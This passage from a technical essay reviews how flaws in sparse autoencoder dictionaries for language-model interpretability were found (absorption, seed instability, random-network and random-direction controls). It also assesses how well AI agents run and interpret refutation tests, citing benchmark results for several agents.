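Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, gave agents the measurable goal of finding training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents.

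The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on those the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, and the researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, it shows that agents can search quickly and productively when each attempt gets a meaningful score.

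In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to optimise. An agent had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

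The agents mostly went wrong in testing and discarding ideas, which is the work they would do under this reply. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent was asked to detect when a model that analyzes tables is given unfamiliar data. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals contained no useful signal. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An agent would make the same mistake if it tried six dictionaries and concluded that networks don't represent features as directions.

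More resources might not have helped, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget and still had many of the same problems. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents readily gave up attractive claims for negative results, but they were poor at judging whether a test was strong enough to refute a claim.

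Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result when they had nothing better to report. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which could well do better.

### Which kind of task is this?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Checking whether a latent returns after retraining and checking whether a network with random weights produces equally good labels are both crisp tasks. The search for dictionary artifacts therefore resembles the work that Chen and colleagues automated, and the reply is convincing here. Agents should be able to run the known checks on far more dictionaries than people could, and much sooner after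 each dictionary appears.

At first, the search for ontology errors is more like the work that the agents failed at in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Someone has to think of another kind of unit, decide what evidence would favour it, and keep going when the first results are disappointing, as they often will be, because a new decomposition has no mature tools and nobody yet knows how to train it well. An agent that abandons an idea after one small experiment would abandon most good alternatives to sparse features along with the bad ones.

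Once somebody has proposed a rival decomposition and a fair test, the task is better defined, and agents can train both decompositions, tune them equally and repeat the comparison across many models. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour: people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. But their benchmarks measured behaviour that people can recognize, such as a false statement or a harmful answer. No benchmark can score a decomposition of a real language model so directly, because nobody knows the right one.

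Researchers would have to use indirect scores instead, and the choice of score would matter a lot. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize against only one benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalize. Agents searching for decompositions with the highest label scores could fail in the same way, by finding units that are easy to describe whether or not the network uses them. Using several unrelated scores, and hiding at least one from the agents, would make this failure less likely.

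## How past flaws in dictionaries were found

More labour would speed up the search for mistakes only if a shortage of labour was slowing it down. The history of SAEs gives some evidence on this. They became popular in October 2023, when Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used them to analyze a one-layer language model. Over the next 28 months, researchers exposed five serious flaws, some in the dictionaries and others in the scores used to judge them. Some of the tests that exposed these flaws were run soon after somebody thought of them, while others had been thought of years before anyone ran a convincing version.

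### Splitting and absorption

The Anthropic paper described feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in Gemma Scope, where one latent responded to tokens beginning with a lower-case L and another to tokens beginning with a capital L. To detect such cases automatically, they trained a simple classifier on one latent, added a second, and checked whether accuracy jumped. They don't consider splitting much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and a researcher can use them together.

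Their main discovery was feature absorption, which is harder to spot. In feature absorption, a specific latent stops a general one from firing and represents the general concept in its place.

If a network represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, s and t, then most S words produce s, while "short" produces s + t. Ideally, the dictionary would have one latent for each direction. Rebuilding "short" would then require strength 1 from both, for a penalty of 2λ. But the second latent can instead point along s + t, scaled to length 1, and rebuild "short" by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The first latent must then be inactive on "short", so the encoder subtracts the amount of t in the activations from the amount of s, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

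Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the misleading one has the lower loss. Unlike the "A-and-B" latent, absorption doesn't take up an extra place in the dictionary, because "short" always starts with S and so no input requires the direction t by itself.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another, and they reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four perpendicular features. One feature occurred in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating whenever that rare feature was present.

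In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Latent 1085 has only about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues erased the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

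A labeller that reads the passages where latent 6510 is active would find words starting with S and label the latent "starts with S". The mistake shows up only in passages where the latent should be active and isn't. Spelling made those passages easy to find, because anyone can check a word's first letter without using the latents. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations) for each of the 26 letters and compared it with the best-matching latent. No dictionary did as well as the probes. The researchers then examined words that the probe classified correctly but the letter's latents missed. Every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, since it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

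The paper came out of LASR Labs, a research programme, in September 2024, 11 months after SAEs became popular. Other researchers had already noticed that latents missed more cases than expected, but didn't know why. An agent could have trained the probes, listed the missed words for each dictionary and removed latents one at a time, and it might well have noticed "short" in the list. The harder steps were choosing a concept with an independently known answer and realizing that the sparsity penalty caused the gaps. With that explanation, researchers could make a general prediction from some odd cases and see that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem.

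Soon afterward, in 2025, Chanin and two others described feature hedging, in which correlated features corrupt the latents of dictionaries that are too narrow. Other researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Splitting was compatible with the hope that a large enough SAE dictionary would list all the network's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested two parts of this view, that the list would be complete and that its entries could not be broken down further.

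To test completeness, they invented a method called stitching. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the combination rebuilt GPT-2's activations. If the error fell, the added latent had supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. An increase in error meant that the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the combination was counting it twice, so they could swap the matching latents instead of adding one.

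Trying every combination would have taken far too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error when added to it. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in one half the size. One of these new latents responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing some information altogether, not just describing it more coarsely.

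For the second part, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The "Albert Einstein" latent broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. The parts of the "rugby" latent included sport, words starting with R and references to Ireland. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of a latent's parts and had it pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

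These results are good evidence that many latents are combinations, but weaker evidence about what the true parts are. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and its sparsity constraint could create artifacts. Its latents also closely resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, so a small dictionary may find "German" and "science" whether or not the network uses them.

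The underlying idea predated Leask and colleagues' paper. According to them, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had predicted in 2023 that the sparsity penalty would favour combined latents, and another group had found such latents in toy models in 2024. Smith's example of nine color-and-shape latents replacing six features is also from 2024. Leask and colleagues' paper came out in February 2025, 16 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, although some of them had published an early account of meta-SAEs in 2024.

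Agents could have shortened part of that delay by training the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, and trying thousands of swaps between them. But someone had to invent stitching and meta-SAEs first. The idea of training an SAE on the directions of another SAE isn't obvious, even though it is easy to carry out.

### The same data with a different seed

If a dictionary lists a network's real features, retraining it with a different seed (the setting that fixes its random starting values) should change little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

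The latents are in an arbitrary order, so the two dictionaries can't be compared entry by entry. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, to give each latent a unique partner and make the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42 per cent of latents met this standard. The figure was 30 per cent in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Meta's larger model Llama 3 8B.

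Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Shared latents had better labels on average, but many unshared latents also had good labels. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, although its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

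Researchers had already compared dictionaries trained from different seeds. In May 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their training was robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between GPT-2 dictionaries. Those dictionaries were smaller and used the ReLU design with the penalty λ‖z‖₁. Paulo and Belrose found that design more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero. They also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. The early result therefore did not carry over to the dictionaries that researchers built later.

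Public dictionaries made the problem harder to notice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Anyone relying on that collection had no second seed to compare. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose suspect its positive results depended on the shared seed.

A shortage of labour looks more likely to have delayed the discovery of this flaw than of the others. The check needed no new concept, and the choice of measure hardly mattered, since taking each latent's nearest neighbour gave almost the same answer as the Hungarian algorithm. If a lab had told an agent to retrain every new SAE design with several seeds, the agent would probably have found the problem soon after the TopK design became popular. Paulo and Belrose published the finding in January 2025,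 15 months after SAEs took off.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses. Seventeen months later, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a more specific explanation of the result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They compared dictionaries across many seeds, models and designs, and found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The other latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial details of the text, but they aren't just noise. They reflect small groups of dimensions that recur across dictionaries, and each dictionary divides those dimensions differently.

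Two dictionaries can cover exactly the same space and still share no latents by Paulo and Belrose's threshold. In four dimensions, for example, one dictionary might use the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another might use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every direction in the first set has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 to every direction in the second, so the threshold would count all eight latents as unshared.

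If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, the reproducible unit in such cases is the group of dimensions, and the single direction is partly a result of chance in training. That is close to an ontology error for one part of the network. An agent could have run the seed test a hundred times and confirmed the instability precisely without finding this explanation.

### Good labels for random networks

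A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an interpretability method that gives equally good results for trained and random networks can't be measuring what training produced. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used random networks as a control in 2018, before SAEs became popular, to test images that highlight which pixels influence a classifier. *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the same control to SAEs in 2023, and label scores clearly differed between the trained one-layer model and the random one.

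Heap and colleagues repeated the control on larger models in January 2025 and revised their paper a year later. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each dictionary. They scored the labels by fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens.

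For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest, the scores overlapped. The test could still give a low score. In another control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time, and the scores fell to near chance.

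Random networks probably do well because they preserve information about which word they received. One latent in an untrained copy of Pythia-6.9B, for instance, responded to the word "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, essays and vehicle documents. Such a latent is easy to label, and its activity is easy to predict, but it reveals nothing about what the model learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models, using a simple measure of how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas, whereas latents in random models still responded to only one or a few. SAEs may well find something real in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues say they don't deny this.

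Agents could have done almost all of this. The untrained versions of the Pythia models were already public, and randomizing weights takes a few lines of code. At the price EleutherAI reported for its own labels, labelling 100 latents costs about nine cents. As with the seed test, a control had passed under one set of conditions, and the result changed on larger models. An agent that reran the control on every new model would have found the change without first suspecting a problem. It would have been less likely to devise the measure of token spread, which depended on an expectation about how trained and random features should differ.

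### Good scores for random directions

In February 2026, 28 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested both the dictionaries and the scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial activations, which they made by creating 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding together about 20 at a time, so they knew which directions the SAEs should find. Then they trained four SAE designs, giving each one 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

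When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, and one of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. All three still had an explained variance of about 0.67. Explained variance measures how well a design reconstructs its input, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Real features vary widely in how often they occur, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with some features thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them very common. These three could reconstruct fairly well with so few features because the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of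 all occurrences in this experiment.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random rule for when each latent should respond, apart from a threshold that training can adjust.
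- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned real features, ordinary SAEs should beat all three easily. The headline results show small gaps:

| Score | Trained SAE | Best random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: how well labels predict when latents are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
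| Probing: how well one latent identifies a concept, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison slightly favors the baselines because it picks the best one for each score. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing, but a fully frozen decoder in the same experiment scored only about 0.56. Soft-frozen directions are also not fully random, because training can still change them considerably. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to 0.31. Causal editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so the scores are insensitive to how much an SAE has learned.

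The tests can still distinguish trained SAEs from the baselines to some extent. Across all the models, layers and baselines in the detailed results, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against SAEs. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right units, but a new design that beat the baselines by a wide margin would deserve more confidence.

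Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already used SAEs to recover known features from artificial data in December 2022, before SAEs became popular. Such tests typically used about two features per dimension, and SAEs did well. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is closer to the ratio in real dictionaries. An agent could have raised the ratio as a matter of routine.

Designing the baselines took more imagination. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 5 per cent of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, though most of its directions had barely moved from their random start. They used the soft-frozen decoder to test how much the learned directions contributed. An agent could have recorded the same numbers, but it would have had to see why they were surprising. Agents also wouldn't have reduced the GPU time. Each SAE took about 12 hours on a high-end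 GPU, so one SAE and its three baselines took about 48 hours.

### Having the idea and running the test

The five cases differ in how long the idea was available before someone ran a convincing test. In the table, months count from October 2023.

| Flaw | Having the idea | Running the convincing test | Work an agent could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 2024, when Chanin and colleagues explained why latents miss cases | September 2024 (month 11) | Train probes, list missed words and remove latents |
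| Combined latents | 2023, as a prediction | February 2025 (month 16) | Train and compare dictionaries, once people had invented stitching and meta-SAEs |
| Dependence on the seed | A routine check, with reassuring results by May 2024 | January 2025 (month 15) | The whole test, but probably not the later explanation |
| Good labels for random networks | 2018 for saliency maps and 2023 for SAEs | January 2025 (month 15) | Nearly everything except the measure of token spread |
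| Good scores despite poor or random directions | 2022 for artificial data; frozen baselines by 2026 | February 2026 (month 28) | The larger artificial test, and the baselines once someone had proposed them |

On one reading of this record, more labour would have saved months. In four of the five cases, at least part of the idea was available well before the convincing test. OpenAI brought the TopK design to large language models in June 2024, so retraining it promptly with new seeds might have exposed its instability up to seven months sooner. BatchTopK appeared in December 2024, 14 months before Korznikov and colleagues showed how badly it could do on artificial data. Researchers could have tried the random-network control on larger models at almost any time after October 2023. These are upper limits on the time saved, because they assume agents as capable as today's, enough GPUs, and someone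 willing to pay for both.

The other reading is that ideas and judgement were scarcer than labour. Two people wrote the paper on seeds and four wrote the one on random networks, so neither project needed many people. Researchers had lacked a reason to repeat checks that had already passed. Finding absorption and combined latents required a new explanation or a new method, and more labour would have helped only afterwards.

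The first reading is more convincing for the seed and random-network tests. Those cases show poor judgement about which checks to repeat, but automated research can partly replace that judgement, because a lab can run the checks without waiting for someone to become suspicious. The second reading better fits absorption and the explanation of unstable latents, which came 17 months after the evidence of instability.

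The record of past flaws probably makes labour look more useful than it generally is, because it includes only flaws that somebody has found, and flaws that take an unfamiliar idea to find are more likely to be missing. The record also consists mainly of dictionary artifacts and misleading scores. Most of the work tested whether an SAE had found the right directions, and only the work on unstable latents came close to showing that single directions were the wrong thing to look for.

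## What AI agents can refute today

People discovered all five of those flaws. When they used language models, it was mostly to write or check labels. In newer systems, a language model guesses what a latent responds to, writes a text that could prove the guess wrong, runs it through the network and interprets the result. Since 2025 these systems have produced a fair number of refutations, mostly of labels or, in work on circuits, of descriptions of what a component does. A few raise suspicions about a dictionary, and none tests whether sparse linear features are the right kind of unit.

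### Sentences that almost fit

An over-broad label can easily pass a weak test. Suppose a latent responds only to cats and its label is "animals". A tester mixes 50 sentences that activate the latent with 50 random ones that don't, and a model uses the label to predict which are which. The model gets all 50 cat sentences right. If one random sentence in 25 mentions another animal, it also gets 48 of the random ones right, for an accuracy of 98 per cent. But if the tester replaces the random sentences with 50 about dogs, horses and foxes, the model gets all of those wrong, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

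In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) automate the search for such close negatives, choosing them by similarity. They report that this harder test exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They also split each label into components, because earlier methods ignored the possibility that a latent responds to several unrelated things. They then refine the labels with an iterative, tree-based search. Both changes improved the labels.

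These tests can't show that the latent itself is a bad unit, and a label with several parts may hide the problem. The latent that responds to cats and diesel engines would get a two-part label, and that label could pass every test against close negatives. Researchers could still count how many of a dictionary's latents need labels like this. If most of them did, that would be a reason to doubt the dictionary, however well the labels scored.

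### Are there latents for reasoning?

Ma and Sojoudi then tested a more ambitious kind of label. Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and several groups had identified latents that supposedly represent this reasoning. A common method was to look for latents that are much more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a latent that merely detected one of those words could be mistaken for one that represents reasoning.

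*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first gives a theoretical reason to expect such latents. Suppose the network's activations contain a cue, such as the presence of "wait", with strength 1 in one direction. They also contain the substance of the reasoning, which varies with how the argument is phrased. Its total strength is also about 1, but it is spread over 100 other directions, so its typical strength in each is 0.1. Even if the dictionary contains exactly these 101 directions, minimising the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ shrinks every strength by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the cue's strength falls to 0.8, while a direction carrying some of the substance stays above zero only if its strength exceeds 0.2, twice the typical value. The code therefore keeps 64 per cent of the cue's squared strength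 and only about 1 per cent of the substance's.

Ma and colleagues prove a general version, in which the part that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. This differs from absorption because it doesn't require one feature to imply another. The theory leaves out how SAEs are actually trained, so Ma and colleagues treat it as a motivation for their experiments, which had three stages:

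1. **Selecting candidates.** A script ranked latents by how much more active they were on reasoning text than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100. Ma and colleagues repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.
2. **Inserting words.** For each candidate, the script found the words and short phrases that activated it most, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured whether the latent became more active.
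3. **Searching for counterexamples.** Google's Gemini 3 Pro examined latents that had passed the second stage. It guessed what pattern each one detected, wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern.

In the third stage, a text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if it kept the latent below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and then judged whether the latent represented reasoning.

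Inserted words alone activated 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates, depending on the combination, but those figures include small effects. In the 14 combinations the paper describes in most detail, the insertions had a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) on 44 per cent of candidates and a negligible one on 26 per cent. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by the strongest effect, so each latent had several chances to look sensitive.

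Gemini then examined 248 of the latents that the words had not activated. It classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

The procedure was only partly automated. People wrote the theory, defined a reasoning feature, chose the texts and set the thresholds. Ordinary scripts ran the first two stages, and the language model did nearly all the work in the third, including the final judgement. Each combination took about an hour on one GPU for the first two stages and two hours for the third. All 14 combinations come to about 42 hours on a single machine, so it would be easy to repeat the procedure for other popular claims about latents.

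A score of 0 out of 248 would be more convincing with a positive control. A procedure that rejected every latent would give the same result, and the paper's main text reports no latent that passed. Researchers could test latents with simpler labels, such as "French", to see whether any pass. It would also help if someone else checked the counterexamples, since Gemini both wrote them and interpreted the results. A paraphrase that stops a latent from activating counts against the latent only if it preserves the reasoning in the original text.

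Still, there is good evidence that these latents detect common phrases, so the label "reasoning" is wrong for most of them. It is less clear what this implies about the dictionaries. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be distributed over many latents or represented nonlinearly. "Reasoning" may also cover so many different computations that no single unit should correspond to it, in which case lacking such a unit is not a flaw in the dictionaries.

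Researchers could narrow this down by training a linear probe to recognize reasoning and searching for counterexamples to it in the same way. If the probe passed, the network would have a suitable direction that was missing from the dictionary. If it also failed, the problem would more likely be the concept or the assumption that a single direction represents it.

Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the candidate latents in Gemma 3 12B. They describe the effects on accuracy as minimal changes or degradations, but some were large. On GPQA, a test of difficult four-option science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. The first two results are worse than guessing, which suggests that the intervention damaged the model's answers generally, so they are poor evidence about whether the latents contribute to reasoning.

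### Finding latents as well as labelling them

In that study, the language model followed a fixed procedure. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system leaves more decisions to the agent and has two loops, one that searches for latents and one that labels them. The labelling loop made the correction from "technology and troubleshooting" to informal French. It stops when the top label stays the same, its ranking barely improves, and new test texts reveal no more counterexamples.

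The search loop starts from a request such as "find features related to Spanish". The agent collects prompts in Spanish and in other languages and records how active every latent is on each prompt. It groups prompts with similar activations, then tests whether each latent is more active in one group than in the rest. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 800 spurious matches, so the agent applies a standard correction for multiple tests and discards latents whose activity differs only slightly between groups. A language model screens the remaining candidates and keeps between 0.2 and 4 per cent of them. The agent can pass these to the labelling loop.

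The search loop rejects latents that don't fit a concept, and the labelling loop rejects labels that don't fit a latent. Neither can change the dictionary, but the labelling loop can report that no single label works. For example, the agent flagged one latent as polysemantic after revisions failed to settle between its two best labels, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". Such a flag is a reason to examine the dictionary, but an agent could also raise it because it failed to think of the right label.

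The results for each revision give little sign that revising labels helps in general. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the original label and its four revisions each ranked first for between 16.7 and 23.3 per cent of latents, close to an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were similar. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first more often than any single revision, for 34 per cent of latents in one layer and 39 per cent in another.

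Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran the search loop on the individual neurons of a small network whose training had forced most of its weights to zero. The loop found neurons that other researchers had identified by hand. This result may matter more for the ontology than the work on labels does, because it shows that the loop doesn't require SAE latents. An agent could search for the same concept among the latents and the neurons of one network and compare the results, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando didn't do.

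### Twenty searches in a fixed dictionary

SAEScientist-Bench, which Tan and colleagues released in September 2026, best shows how current agents handle this kind of evidence. It uses dictionaries of 131,072 latents for the language model Gemma 2 9B. Ten agents without internet access each attempted all 20 tasks three times, for a total of 600 investigations.

The overall score is the average of the scores for prominence, separation and steering. To measure steering, Tan and colleagues add the latent's direction to the model's activations while the model answers 20 ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in each answer. The steering score is the average of these ratings minus the average without steering or with a random direction, whichever is higher, converted to a 100-point scale.

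| Agent | Prominence | Separation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert latents | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

Of the ten agents, Kimi K3 had the best overall score and Luna the worst. The agents' latents were nearly as good as the Expert latents at separating texts but much worse at steering. Grok had the best steering score of the agents, 31.47, which means its latents raised the rating by about 1.3 points out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the Expert latents.

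The comparison somewhat favours the Expert latents, because Tan and colleagues had used the evaluation texts when choosing them. Even so, the Expert latents are not always the best available. For property listings, the Expert latent had a steering score of about 39, while two latents that agents chose scored 90 and 94, although both often made the model's output incoherent.

Two of Claude Opus 5's investigations show what an agent can and can't yet do. In the "cat" task, it found a latent with an activation of 32.9 on a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill. It then tested the latent on phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. The activation was 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that the latent detected a string of letters, rejected it, and chose the Expert latent, whose activations on those phrases were 1.3 and 0.

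In one of its attempts at the "Portuguese" task, Opus 5 designed an equally good test. It wrote Portuguese, Spanish and English versions of a passage about a trip to a bakery. The latent it was considering activated at 3.8 on the Portuguese version, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English. That should have ruled out the latent, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. The latent had no steering effect, and the overall score for the task was 13.9. Kimi K3 found the Expert latent for the same task and scored 95.

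The agent had to submit something, but it could have found a much better latent. It failed because it misread the results, not because it chose the wrong experiment. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a latent for clinical symptoms. Its chosen latent was strongly active on the medical history of a patient with no symptoms, and its report dismissed this as negligible. Such mistakes lower the chance that any one test exposes a flaw, and running more tests won't make up for that if the agent keeps ignoring the results. But at least some of these mistakes would be easy to prevent with a simple script that rejects any latent more active on a control text than on text about the concept it supposedly represents.

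GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Portuguese is more encouraging, despite its score. Sol compared three latents, including the Expert latent, on six texts. The Expert latent's activation was 21.0 and 26.8 on two Portuguese texts, but 33.7 on an English text *about* the Portuguese language. So it seems to respond to the subject of Portuguese as well as to text written in it. On these texts, the latent would fail the false-positive standard that Ma and colleagues used for reasoning.

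Sol submitted another latent, which was inactive on the English text. This latent separated the benchmark's texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the Expert latent, scoring 88.8 compared with 85.0. But it responded to Portuguese more weakly than hundreds of other latents did, with an average rank of 643 compared with 13 for the Expert latent. Its prominence score was therefore only 4, and its overall score was 64. Sol got no credit for finding a real fault in the label of a latent that the benchmark treats as the standard, though prominence may be a reasonable thing to want in a latent.

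A good score doesn't show that an agent was careful. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly equal overall scores and chose the Expert latent about equally often, in 25 and 24 of their 60 investigations. But in 21 investigations Sonnet 5 came across the Expert latent and never tested it, while Opus 5 did this in 5. Developers who want agents that refute claims would need to score the tests an agent runs as well as its final choice.

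These abilities will probably improve. Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the agents' rankings on the benchmark and on a general index of AI capability. Stronger models should misread fewer results, but that alone wouldn't let them question the dictionary, because every task takes it as given.

### Refuting descriptions of circuits

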